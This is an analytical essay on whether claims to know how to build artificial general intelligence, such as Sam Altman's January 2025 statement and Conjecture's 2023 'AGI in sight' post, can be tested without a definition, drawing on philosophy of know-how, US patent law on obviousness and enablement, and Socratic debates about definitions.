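# Can a Claim to Know How to Build General Intelligence Be Tested Without Defining It?

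## Claims to know how to build general intelligence, and what critics ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human breadth of intellectual ability. Computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as chess, but a single AGI could run a software project from start to finish, apply biology to an engineering problem and write a good novel. Beyond that rough description, people disagree about what the term covers. Several companies exist largely to build AGI, and some of their leaders and employees have said that they know how, or that no serious obstacle remains.

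A claim to know how to build general intelligence can include two kinds of detail. A goal specification describes what would count as having built it, and a method specification describes the steps for building it. For example, a company that promises a battery with twice the energy per kilogram has given only a goal specification. A chemist who describes a new way to make electrodes, without saying how good the battery will be, has given only a method specification.

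### Altman's sentence of January 2025

The best-known claim comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On his personal blog, Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". A prediction follows directly. The first AI agents, he wrote, might start work alongside human employees during 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". (An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision.)

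Altman claims less here than many readers thought. He does not say that OpenAI has built AGI, and when rumours spread two weeks later that it had, he denied them on X (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). He names no year or price for AGI. He expresses confidence that OpenAI has the know-how to build it, meaning knowledge of how to do something as opposed to knowledge that something is so, but he does not describe that know-how. Elsewhere in the essay he admits that there is "still so much we don't know", that OpenAI had no idea at the start how much capital it would need, and that it will have to build things it can barely imagine now. So in January 2025 OpenAI did not yet know everything it would have to build.

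TIME reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, rejected the idea that AGI is "basically a solved problem". In the same month, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that plenty of unsolved research problems remained. He was responding to online hype in general, and he did not say which of those problems had to be solved to reach AGI. If Altman's "we know how" means that OpenAI has a finished design, Marcus contradicts him, and Brown's remark is awkward for the company. If it means that OpenAI knows which direction to work in, all three could be right.

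Altman describes the goal as AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The natural place to look for that understanding is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This specifies a goal, but loosely. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, which would give different answers. The charter also does not settle whether plumbing and nursing count, or how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need.

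In an interview that Bloomberg published the same week, Altman also called AGI "a very sloppy term". He said that one could find people who would call each of the five levels on OpenAI's own scale of progress AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. His own rough test was whether a system can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do. He acknowledged that this leaves open whether the system must do the whole job or part of it, how autonomous it must be, and whether it must match the best in the field or the 98th percentile. He said he had no precise answers yet.

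A second essay soon afterwards, Altman's *Three Observations* (2025), changed the meaning again, to a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is a lower bar than outperforming people at most paid work. By the end of the year, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he was telling a podcast host "we never defined that" and proposing that everyone agree AGI had gone "whooshing by". The charter did define it, but if the chief executive gives that definition so little weight, it is hard to use it to establish what his January sentence meant.

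*Three Observations* also contains the closest thing Altman gives to a method. He writes that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", the resources being chiefly computing power and data, and that the technical road ahead looks fairly clear. If *I* is intelligence and *R* is resources, then *I* = *a* log *R* + *b*, so each equal step up in *I* requires multiplying *R* by the same factor. This is a recipe of sorts, in which using more resources brings steady gains. Applying it to AGI would require a unit for *I*, the constants *a* and *b*, and, most importantly, the value of *I* at which a system counts as AGI. Altman supplies none of them. Without a goal specification that sets the target value, the method is incomplete, because the formula can't be used to calculate the resources needed or their cost.

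The prediction about agents has a date, unlike the sentence about AGI. But Altman hedges it twice ("we believe", "may"), requires only the "first" agents, and gives no figure for a material change in output. The prediction also has little bearing on the claim about AGI, because agents could have transformed offices in 2025 while AGI stayed out of reach, or failed even if OpenAI's broader plan was sound. This report later covers how the prediction turned out, along with other past claims.

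OpenAI had a financial interest in whether people believed the claim. TIME reported that the company was losing billions of dollars a year, expected no profit before 2029 and had just announced a plan to restructure. Such a company benefits if investors believe that the remaining work mostly requires money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. In an undisclosed agreement, the two companies reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion, and left the declaration to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. OpenAI therefore had the power to declare when it was free of its obligations.

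*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows these terms over seven years. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue regardless of its "technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. While the clause was in force, Altman had to be careful how he used the term. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, he states that his use of "AGI" there does not alter the definitions in the Microsoft agreement. None of this shows that he was wrong in January 2025, but it does mean that his confidence alone is weak evidence that he was right.

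### Conjecture's six months

Two years earlier a much smaller company had made a bolder claim for the opposite purpose. Conjecture works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, and its staff wanted to raise an alarm. Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023) opens with the statement that AGI is coming soon, with a "significant probability" of arrival in less than five years, that is, before February 2028. The staff then write that they can think of no obstacle that would hold out for more than six months once people put effort into removing it. (Their sentence has so many negatives that, read word for word, it comes out as the reverse. The lines around it leave no doubt about the meaning.)

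As support, they list recent systems: programs that play many video games, models that handle images and speech, and robots that learn. They add that AI is already superhuman at "just about any task" for which someone defines a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Several readers at the time called that plainly false.

The six-month claim covers only obstacles that Conjecture's staff had "in mind", so an obstacle that nobody had yet noticed would not count against it. The six months for each obstacle begin only when the effort to overcome it begins, and the staff do not say how much effort that takes or who must make it. They also do not say how many obstacles there are. Ten obstacles that had to be overcome one after another, at six months each, would take five years, which is the full length of Conjecture's forecast. The staff asked readers who did know of major obstacles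 to say so without naming them, for reasons discussed later in this report.

Unlike Altman, Conjecture does not claim to know how to build AGI. It claims that the large AI companies, with their resources, will solve whatever problems remain. One can believe this without having a design for AGI, but it requires some confidence about what those problems will be like. That confidence is hard to reconcile with Conjecture's statement in the same post that no one knows how to predict AI capabilities. The staff mean this as a reason for fear, and perhaps it is one, but it is also a reason to doubt a six-month estimate for problems that nobody has yet worked on.

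The staff write that general AIs already exist and "just are not powerful enough yet to count as True AGIs", but they do not say how powerful an AI must be to count as one.

Conjecture is unusually frank about its interests. Its staff tell readers to treat what they write as biased, and concede that others could see the company as a competitor of the laboratories it criticises. If AGI is near and dangerous, safety work becomes more urgent and easier to fund, and the post ends with an invitation to work with the company. OpenAI and Conjecture thus promoted opposite messages, but it was convenient for both to believe that AGI was close and that nothing major stood in the way.

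### What the critics want

Critics often call such claims "vague", but the complaint covers several largely unrelated requests.

One request from critics is to define the goal. A commenter on Conjecture's post asked for the defining characteristics of a "True AGI". The commenter pointed out that language models such as ChatGPT are already AGIs on the broadest definition, so anyone who uses the word to exclude them is relying on unstated assumptions. The commenter then listed some candidate characteristics. Is a True AGI just a more competent version of current systems, with no major design change? Must it run continuously and have a long-term memory? Must it have its own goals, or would a text predictor that imitates an agent do? Must it beat people at everything, or may it be superhuman at some things and poor at others?

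The choice of definition changes the list of obstacles. If more competence of the same kind is enough, the remaining work may be little more than building larger models, but if the machine needs a lasting memory, someone has to work out how to give it one. Conjecture's statement that no serious obstacle remains could be true under one definition and false under another, so readers can't tell what it claims without knowing which one its staff had in mind. When another commenter used a standard definition, a machine that behaves intelligently over many domains, the reply was that existing systems seemed to do that already, in which case a five-year forecast of AGI was not very interesting.

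In 2022, before either claim, George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai and blogs as geohot, had argued that one must ask what one would recognise as AGI before asking how to build it. He suspected that there was no "real" answer, since people see intelligence in simple things and miss it in complex ones. He still chose a definition, a machine capable of taking almost any human job, and worked out what it would need: eyes and ears, a body that fits where human bodies fit, about sixteen hours of running for eight of charging, some memory, goals, and above all the ability to learn on the job. That definition makes robotics unavoidable, whereas robotics hardly matters for Altman's rough test, which he illustrated with a software engineer hired as a remote employee. Defining the goal gave Hotz only part of a method. He concluded that robots must learn in the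 real world by trial and reward, but conceded that nobody can write down the complete reward for driving a car, let alone for living a life.

A second request is for a description of the method. Oscar Davies, who writes critical essays on AI, wants one from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a company devoted to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). In a long podcast interview, Sutskever predicted that machines would learn as people do, and then surpass them, within five to twenty years. Davies complains that he never says how anyone will build them. When the interviewer asked what would let a machine learn like a teenager learning to drive, Sutskever pointed to the "value function", a learner's sense, partway through a task, of whether it is going well. Davies objects that this names something human learners have without explaining how to engineer it. When pressed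 again, Sutskever declined to answer. According to Davies, speakers in such interviews tend to pass quickly over how AGI will come about and then talk at length about the world it will bring.

The complaint describes the interview fairly, but it does not establish Davies's conclusion that no one knows how to build AGI. The lack of a published method is evidence for that conclusion, but not proof. It is also odd to accuse Sutskever of claiming knowledge he lacks, since he says in the same conversation that these are systems "we don't know how to build". He is making a forecast. People sometimes forecast inventions whose workings they cannot describe, and whether they are entitled to do so is a separate question from whether they know how to build them.

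Others ask for a date or an estimate of how long the remaining obstacles will take, which a person can give while refusing the critics' other requests. One commenter under Conjecture's post suggested that people who did not want to name the obstacles could at least say how much time they expected them to add. The commenter's own estimate was about three years. Altman told Bloomberg that AGI, which he had just called sloppily defined, would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later set March 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher and, as The Decoder reported, said that they would "define what that means" when the time came. People who set a deadline can hardly miss it if they also decide, when it arrives, what counts as meeting it.

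A critic who gets one of these things may still lack the others, and the person making the claim may not owe critics all of them. Someone may know how to do a thing without being able to define it. An outsider may be able to show that a claim is false on every reasonable reading without settling which one the speaker intended. We therefore need to ask which of these demands, if any, a person must meet to count as knowing how to build general intelligence, and which they must meet before anyone else can test whether they know.

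## What "obvious" and "knowing how to build it" can mean

"We know how to build AGI" could mean anything from "no law of nature forbids it" to "we have built one". Stronger versions of the claim need more evidence, and evidence that establishes the weakest barely supports the strongest.

### Five readings, from weakest to strongest

The weakest version of the claim is that AGI is physically possible. Human brains are good evidence for this, since they are physical objects with general intelligence. To refute it, someone would need to prove that no machine could match them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines two attempts. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a machine could never recognise the truth of a certain logical statement about itself, although people can. His argument assumes that a program on a real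 computer is more like an ideal reasoner, which instantly proves everything provable, than like a person. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, but his result still allows a program to outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet. Neither argument refutes the possibility of AGI, but a company that meant only that AGI is possible would be claiming nothing special about itself.

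A stronger claim is that some general approach should work, such as training ever larger models on ever more data. Steady gains from the approach would support the claim, especially if its defenders predicted them in advance. It would count against the claim if the gains stopped well short of AGI despite continued effort. The claim is still hard to refute, because defenders can always say that the approach needs more time or a small modification. Enough modifications would make it a different approach, so the speaker needs to say beforehand what the approach includes.

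A still stronger claim is that only effort and money are still needed. To support it, the speaker would need a list of the remaining tasks, each similar to something people have done before, with an estimate of what each would cost. One necessary task that nobody has any idea how to do would refute the claim. Conjecture's claim that no obstacle would last six months was roughly of this kind, but it didn't come with such a list.

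Someone who says there is a plan others could follow is claiming more, because the plan must work without its inventors. The best support would be for a competent outside team to follow the plan and succeed. If the team follows it and fails, or has to work out the crucial steps itself, the claim is false. Unlike someone who claims only that AGI is possible, a person making this claim must specify the method.

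The strongest claim is that someone has already built AGI. The evidence would be the machine itself, which we would compare with a goal specification. Without one, two people can agree about everything the machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A team could build AGI but be unable to write a plan others could follow, perhaps because the result depended on a lucky training run or on skills its engineers can't describe.

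"Obvious" adds a claim about how easily informed people can see the answer. Birds made it obvious that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone knew how to build an aeroplane. Someone who calls AGI obvious could mean that it is obviously possible, that it is obvious which approach will work, or that the remaining steps are obvious. If the steps are obvious, most people who know the field should be able to list them, and the lists should roughly agree. Disagreement among experts is therefore strong evidence against "it is obvious", but weaker evidence against "we know how", because one company may know something the others don't.

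### Plans, grind and insight

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types. Some give dates and outcomes, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios describe what would follow if, say, human-level AI became cheap to copy. Others are about problems with an approach or about the whole field. Plans are predictions that anyone who carries out certain steps will reach a certain goal. For example, whole brain emulation is the idea that people could build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.

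A plan is a conditional prediction that if someone does *P*, they will get *G*. The plan is refuted only if someone does *P* and does not get *G*. If nobody does *P*, the plan remains untested. To test it, outsiders need specifications of both the method, *P*, and the goal, *G*. Altman's "we know how to build AGI" has the form of a plan with the steps left out. If AGI fails to appear, OpenAI can reply that it has not finished the steps yet. That might be true, but nobody outside the company could check it.

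Detail alone does not make a plan sound. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed a summer project for ten people at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They expected a "significant advance" on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues class the proposal as a plan and find much to praise in it: the organisers broke the problem into parts, proposed simple models for some of them and pointed to earlier successes. At the time it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. It was wildly wrong. The organisers understood certain concepts informally, could express some of that understanding in a formal model, and assumed that they could express the rest. (Psychologists have since found that people overrate their understanding of much simpler things.)

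The organisers needed to know whether the remaining work required grind or insight. Armstrong and colleagues use "grind" for hard work and resources applied to a problem with confidence that they will be enough. A problem requires insight if hard work can't solve it without a new, unexpected idea. The difference is one of degree, but it matters a great deal for forecasting. Moore's law, the long and fairly regular growth in the power of computer chips, came from the grind of thousands of engineers. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, since the nineteenth century, and it is hard to see how anyone would predict the date of a proof.

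Managers are often good at estimating how long a project of hard, routine work will take, but they do worse when they are directly involved in it. This probably affects AI companies' forecasts of their own success, since they are about as directly involved as anyone can be.

Assuming grind makes a forecast more accurate only if someone has first shown that grind is enough. Many older forecasts used Moore's law to estimate the year when computers would reach some level of power, and predicted AI for that year. Even if the trend in computing power were perfectly reliable, these forecasts would still depend on a forecaster's judgement that this much power leads to AI. Altman's formula relating intelligence to the logarithm of resources has the same gap. Experts judge poorly when a task is unique and they get no feedback on their earlier judgements, and both are true of predicting when AGI will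 arrive. They can do better by breaking the problem into parts they can estimate separately.

Whole brain emulation is one of the few cases in which Armstrong and colleagues find the argument for grind convincing. Copying a brain requires scanning it in enough detail, turning the scan into a model and running the model on a powerful enough computer, but it does not require understanding how intelligence works. People can measure progress on each of these steps, and the goal is unusually clear, since the simulation should behave like the brain it copies. There could still be a hidden need for insight, for instance if nobody can work out which details of a brain cell the model must include. But a critic can at least point to the step where the problem would arise, which is not possible with "we know how to build AGI" because that claim comes with no list of steps.

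### Whether anyone can know how to do what nobody has done

Someone who says "we know how to build AGI" is making a claim about themselves, unlike someone who says only "AGI is coming". Philosophers disagree about what know-how is, and their theories differ on whether anyone can know how to build AGI before someone has built it.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that know-how is not knowledge of facts. On the usual interpretation, he took it to be an ability, or a set of dispositions to act skilfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his best-known argument. Suppose that acting intelligently always required considering some fact first. People can consider a fact well or badly, so considering it intelligently would require considering another fact first, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin to act. Ryle added that nobody could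 turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one just by telling him a set of truths.

If know-how is an ability, people can have it before they use it, so Ryle's view does not rule out knowing how to build something new. But it is hard to find out whether they have it. Young's *Knowledge How, Ability, and the Type-Token Distinction* discusses Ryle's example of a soldier who hits the bull's-eye. One hit might be luck, so to find out whether the soldier knows how to shoot, we watch what happens when the wind strengthens or the target moves. A company that has not built AGI doesn't have even one success to show. Its only evidence is its record of doing other things, such as building language models, and we have to decide how much that record counts.

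Young separates a type of action from particular versions of it, and argues that someone can know how to do a version they cannot do themselves if they can do the general type and the version is possible. When he wrote, the record for sit-ups was 133,986 in thirty hours. Young argues that the record holder also knew how to do 133,987, though he had never done it. By contrast, no skater knows how to do a salchow, a figure-skating jump, with 1,000 turns, because no human body could do one. Cases between these two are harder. If nobody has done a salchow with six turns and nobody can show that it is possible, Young thinks that skaters have at best a hypothesis about how to do it.

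On this account, if AGI is like the extra sit-up, the same kind of system that OpenAI already builds, only larger, then the company's record is good evidence that it knows how to build it. If AGI is more like the extra turns, and needs a lasting memory or a body that can learn in the real world, the record is much weaker evidence. Young admits that the boundaries between types of action are fuzzy, and they may be fuzzier still for AI systems. But asking whether AGI is the same kind of system is more specific than asking whether OpenAI "knows how".

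In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's view and held that know-how is knowledge of a fact. According to Boylan's *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* (2024), they define knowing how to perform a task as knowing, of at least one method, that you could use it to perform the task, and knowing this "under a practical mode of presentation".

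The phrase about presentation is meant to answer an objection. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells you, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You now know a fact about how to swim, but you might still drown. Stanley and Williamson say you do not yet know the fact in a practical way. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that it brings back the know-how the theory was supposed to explain. Defenders have a better answer to Ryle's regress, which is that people often use facts without stopping to consider them, as when someone turns a doorknob while thinking about something else.

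On Stanley and Williamson's view, someone can know how to build something that nobody has built. An engineer can know before construction begins that a design is a way to build a certain bridge. But the way must exist, and the engineer must have identified it and know that it works. "Train larger models" might count as a way to build general intelligence, or it might be a label for thousands of different ways, most of which fail, and the theory gives little help in deciding which. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Stanley's later book for saying surprisingly little about what ways are.

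Stanley distinguishes between how you could swim given your present physical state and how you could swim after training. If you know only how you could swim after training, you do not yet know how to swim. In the same way, a company that could build AGI after several more years of successful research does not yet know how to build it, even if its research direction is right.

OpenAI's belief about how to build AGI could also be true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Yuri Cath in which a man called Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book. The instructions he reads are correct, but the author has filled the rest of the book with misleading ones. Cath thinks Charlie knows how to change the bulb, but other philosophers are less sure. If a lucky true belief is not enough for knowing how, OpenAI could one day build AGI as it intended and still not have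 known how in January 2025. Success would be evidence of earlier knowledge, but not proof.

In ordinary speech, people seem to use "know how" in both senses. Boylan imagines Alice, a ski instructor who gives perfect lessons but can't ski. It sounds right to say during a lesson that Alice knows how to ski, but it sounds absurd when we watch her try and repeatedly fall. Boylan concludes that claims of know-how have one reading that entails ability and another that does not. An investor who hears "we know how to build AGI" may well think the company is able to build it, while the speaker can later claim to have meant only the sense that doesn't entail ability.

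Altman does not need to understand every step himself, whichever theory is right. A company's know-how may be spread over hundreds of people, just as two people can make a risotto together when only one of them knows how to season it.

That leaves know-how that people can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist stays upright by steering in the direction the bicycle is falling, but few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off. Some skilled people are even wrong about what they do. Ball players who know how to catch believe that they watch the ball the whole way, but they shift their gaze ahead of it while it is in flight.

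So a person who can't describe their method, or who describes it wrongly, may still have the know-how. This is a fair reply to critics who take the lack of a published method as proof of ignorance. But a cyclist who can't explain balance can show the skill by riding, while nobody can yet give such a demonstration for AGI, because nobody has built it or practised the whole task. Unspoken skill can support a claim about the parts that people have practised, such as running a very large training job, but it isn't evidence of whether those parts are enough to produce AGI.

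### How US patent courts test both words

Philosophers disagree about what these terms mean, but US judges in patent cases regularly have to decide whether an invention was obvious and whether the inventor has really told others how to make it. Their tests are useful for comparison, although they serve a different purpose.

An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field who knew the relevant earlier work. If a challenger argues that such a person would have combined known techniques, judges ask whether the person would have had a reason to combine them and a reasonable expectation of success, which requires more than a hunch but less than certainty. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, explained in *In re O'Farrell* (1988) that an invention is not obvious merely because earlier work suggested a promising general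 approach and gave only general guidance on how to carry it out. By that standard, how to build AGI is not obvious to someone who has only a general approach.

Almost any invention looks easy once somebody has explained it. To guard against hindsight, judges assess obviousness as of a date before the patent application disclosed the invention. They may also consider whether people had long wanted the invention and others had tried and failed to make it, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). AI researchers wanted human-level machines for decades and failed to build them, which suggests that the way to do it was not obvious during those decades, but doesn't show that it is still hidden. Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the Dartmouth proposal looks more foolish now than it should have in 1955.

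In US patent law, the test for "knowing how" is called enablement. A patent application must describe the invention in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", so that a skilled person could make and use it. Under this test, a person can know how to build something before anyone has built it, if they can describe it well enough for others to build. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, had not yet sent intelligible speech over a wire when he applied for his telephone patent in February 1876, and the Supreme Court later upheld it.

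A description can leave some experiments to the reader. In *In re Wands* (1988), the Federal Circuit listed eight factors for deciding when the experimentation becomes excessive:

- how much experimentation is necessary
- how much guidance the inventor gives
- whether there are working examples
- the nature of the invention
- the state of earlier work
- the skill of people in the field
- how predictable the field is
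- how broad the claims are

A patent on AGI based on what Altman has published would do badly on most of these, beginning with the guidance.

The US Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned an inventor that defined its invention by what it does. Amgen had developed antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking its action. It identified 26 of them by their chemical sequence but claimed every antibody that does both things, which its rival Sanofi said could include millions more. To find the rest, Amgen offered a "roadmap" that involved making a range of antibodies and testing which attach to PCSK9, which of those attach in the right place, and which of those block it. It also suggested altering known antibodies slightly and testing the results. The Court unanimously held that these methods were little more than research assignments. According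 to an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, the Court compared Amgen to someone who claims every combination that opens a lock with 100 tumblers of 20 positions each, but tells others to find those combinations by trying them at random.

The US Supreme Court relied on much older cases for the rule that "the more one claims, the more one must enable." In 1854 it had upheld seven of Samuel Morse's claims to the telegraph but struck down the eighth, which covered any use of electric current to print characters at a distance. Two other inventors made a poor lamp with carbonised paper and claimed all fibrous and textile materials. The patent's owners later sued over Thomas Edison's use of bamboo in his lamp, which he had chosen after painstaking experiments, and lost. The Court also rejected a glue company's claim to any starch glue with substantially the same properties as animal glue.

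OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by what it does and leaves open what kind of machine would do it. If the method is to train larger models, test whether they are general and try again, it looks a lot like Amgen's roadmap. But the same judgment could give a defender of OpenAI some help. The US Supreme Court allows an inventor to give only a few examples if they also identify a general quality that makes the whole class work. It also allows reasonable testing, such as brickmakers adjusting the amount of coal dust to suit their clay. The defender could say that scale is the general quality in AI, but they would then have to show that its effect continues all the way to AGI.

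The comparison fails because the two claims differ in scope. Amgen lost because it wanted to stop others from making any antibody in a huge class, while Altman needs to build only one AGI to make good on his claim. The US Supreme Court did not doubt that Amgen had enabled its 26 antibodies, and Amgen's roadmap could be a good way to find a twenty-seventh. Trial and error can therefore count as knowing how, if there is good reason to expect it to succeed. Amgen could base that expectation on its 26 successes, but a company trying to build its first AGI has no earlier successes to rely on.

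Patent law also grants a temporary monopoly in exchange for disclosure. A company that keeps its method secret and seeks no patent has not agreed to that exchange. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether it knows how to build general intelligence, but they also can't conclude that it doesn't.

The test for obviousness is even harder to apply to AGI. Judges apply it to an invention that someone has already described, and they can check what ordinary members of a working field know. People disagree about what AGI is, and it is unclear who would count as having ordinary skill in building it. The Dartmouth organisers had as good a claim to expertise as anyone in 1955, and they expected significant progress in one summer.

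## Whether knowing about a goal requires a definition of it

An inventor who applies for a patent must say what the invention is. The people who claim to know how to build AGI have been much vaguer, and some critics think that this alone defeats the claim. Their argument has three premises:

1. To know that a method will produce a goal, *G*, one must know what *G* is.
2. To know what *G* is, one must be able to define it precisely.
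3. The people who claim to know how to build AGI can't define it precisely.

If all three are true, these people do not know that their method will produce AGI. There is reason to be suspicious of this argument, because it uses no facts about computers and so would work just as well against a company with excellent engineers and a sound plan.

The third premise is at least roughly true of Altman, who told Bloomberg that he had no precise answers about what AGI must be able to do. The first is hard to reject outright, since someone with no idea what a quiche is can't know that a recipe will produce one. That leaves the second, the definition premise, which is much older than AI.

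### Socrates's demand for definitions

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his father for murder over the death of a hired labourer. His relatives think it impious for a son to do this. Euthyphro says they are wrong and claims to have accurate knowledge of piety and impiety, so Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer. Socrates wants the one feature that makes all pious actions pious, so that he can use it as a model to judge any action.

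In the *Meno*, Socrates goes further. Meno asks whether virtue can be taught, and Socrates says he can't know this because he doesn't know what virtue is. He asks whether someone who has no idea who Meno is could know whether Meno is handsome or rich.

Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, finds two principles in such passages. The first is that someone who does not know what *F* is can't know whether any particular thing is an *F*. The second is that such a person can't know anything of ethical substance about *F* in general. The critics of AI companies need the first principle, because knowing that a method will produce AGI means knowing that the resulting machine will be an AGI.

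Meno soon turns the demand against Socrates. He asks how Socrates can look for virtue if he does not know at all what it is, and how he would know that he had found it if he came across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma that would make discovery impossible: people can't search for what they know, since they already have it, or for what they don't know, since they would not know what to look for.

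Socrates responds by asking an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The given square has sides two feet long, so the new one must have an area of eight square feet. The boy doubles the sides and gets sixteen, tries three feet and gets nine, and with some leading questions arrives at the right answer, a square built on the diagonal. Socrates concludes that the boy's soul is remembering what it learned before birth. Whether or not that is true, the boy could recognise wrong answers before he could give the right one.

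But the boy, unlike Meno, knows exactly what he is looking for, a square with an area of eight square feet. He can check an answer by counting, but he lacks a method for finding one. Meno's puzzle is much harder to answer when the goal is unclear, as it is with virtue and arguably with AGI.

### Geach's objection and the replies

In a 1966 commentary on the *Euthyphro*, the philosopher Peter Geach called Socrates' way of thinking about definitions a fallacy. On his reading, Socrates holds that nobody can know they are applying a word correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use for finding the criterion. Geach replied that people know "heaps of things" that they state in words they can't define, and that a set of examples is sometimes more useful than a definition. A child can learn to tell squares from other shapes by looking at several of each.

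Geach did not think that examples always help. If people roughly agree on the examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them. They can also start from a criterion they agree on and use it to check the examples. Geach thought that if they agree on neither, the discussion is futile and any benefit is accidental. The exchange under Conjecture's post came close to this, because the participants disagreed about both whether ChatGPT was already an AGI and how to decide.

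Several scholars of Plato, including Gregory Vlastos, John Beversluis and Gerasimos Santas, have answered that Socrates held no such extreme view. In the *Laches*, for instance, he lists several kinds of courageous people and asks what they have in common. On this reading of the *Euthyphro*, a person needs a definition to settle borderline or controversial cases, such as whether to prosecute one's father, but can know ordinary cases without one. Green (2023), in *The "Socratic Fallacy" and the Priority of Controversy*, points out that Socrates asks for a definition only after Euthyphro has claimed to know more about piety than most people do and has used that claim to defend something his own family thinks is wrong.

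Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates did hold the strong view. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates reproaches himself for calling parts of some speeches beautiful when he couldn't say what beauty is, and nothing in the text suggests that these were difficult cases. Whoever is right about Plato, relying on examples is risky, because everyone may agree on an example and be mistaken. Most Greeks would have called harming one's enemies just, but Socrates argues in the *Republic* that it is never just to harm anyone.

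Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, accepts that Plato was committed to the principle but denies that it is a fallacy. Plato meant by knowledge something that a person can explain, so someone without a definition may lack knowledge in this sense and still have beliefs good enough to start looking for one. In a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes, Prior compares this search to any work of classification. People gather supposed examples, look for a criterion, and use it to throw out those that don't fit. At the start they need only reasonable confidence that some of the examples are genuine.

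This helps Plato more than it helps critics of AI companies. OpenAI may lack knowledge of how to build AGI in Prior's demanding sense, but an investor or a regulator mostly wants to know whether the company's confidence is justified. It could be justified without a definition. Failing to define something may not even be evidence of ignorance. Futter (2019) argues in *The Socratic fallacy undone* that Socrates himself treats such a failure as a sign that the speaker has not yet put his knowledge into words.

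On Prior's view, too, some knowledge doesn't require a definition. Someone who says it is raining can explain how they know by pointing out of the window. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates similarly says that people who disagree about numbers, sizes or weights can count, measure or use a scale, but that they have no such procedure for right and wrong. Wolfsdorf suggests that Socrates wanted definitions to take the place of the missing procedure. If so, whether a claim about AGI needs a definition depends on whether people who disagree about general intelligence can settle the matter with a procedure like weighing.

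### Words that nobody can define completely

Ludwig Wittgenstein, who influenced Geach, doubted that the things a word applies to always share a common feature. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has neither. Some require skill and others only luck. He found no feature common to all games, but many overlapping similarities, like those in build or eye colour among members of a family, and he called these "family resemblances". People can teach, play and invent games without defining the word "game". They can also draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose, such as deciding which games a gambling tax covers, but the word was usable before anyone did so.

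"Intelligence" may be a word of this kind. If so, it lacks a definition because of the kind of word it is, and we can infer very little from that about the people who use it.

Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that even words with apparently exact definitions have gaps. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) discusses his example of a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it but gives off a new kind of radiation. Nothing that people have said or done so far settles whether it is gold. Waismann called this possibility "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. We can make "tall" precise by choosing a height, but we can't close every gap in "gold", because we don't know in advance what strange cases will turn up. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults Waismann for not clearly separating cases that the word leaves undecided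 from cases that we merely cannot verify. Disputes about AGI similarly mix uncertainty about what a machine can do with disagreement about what to call a machine whose abilities are known.

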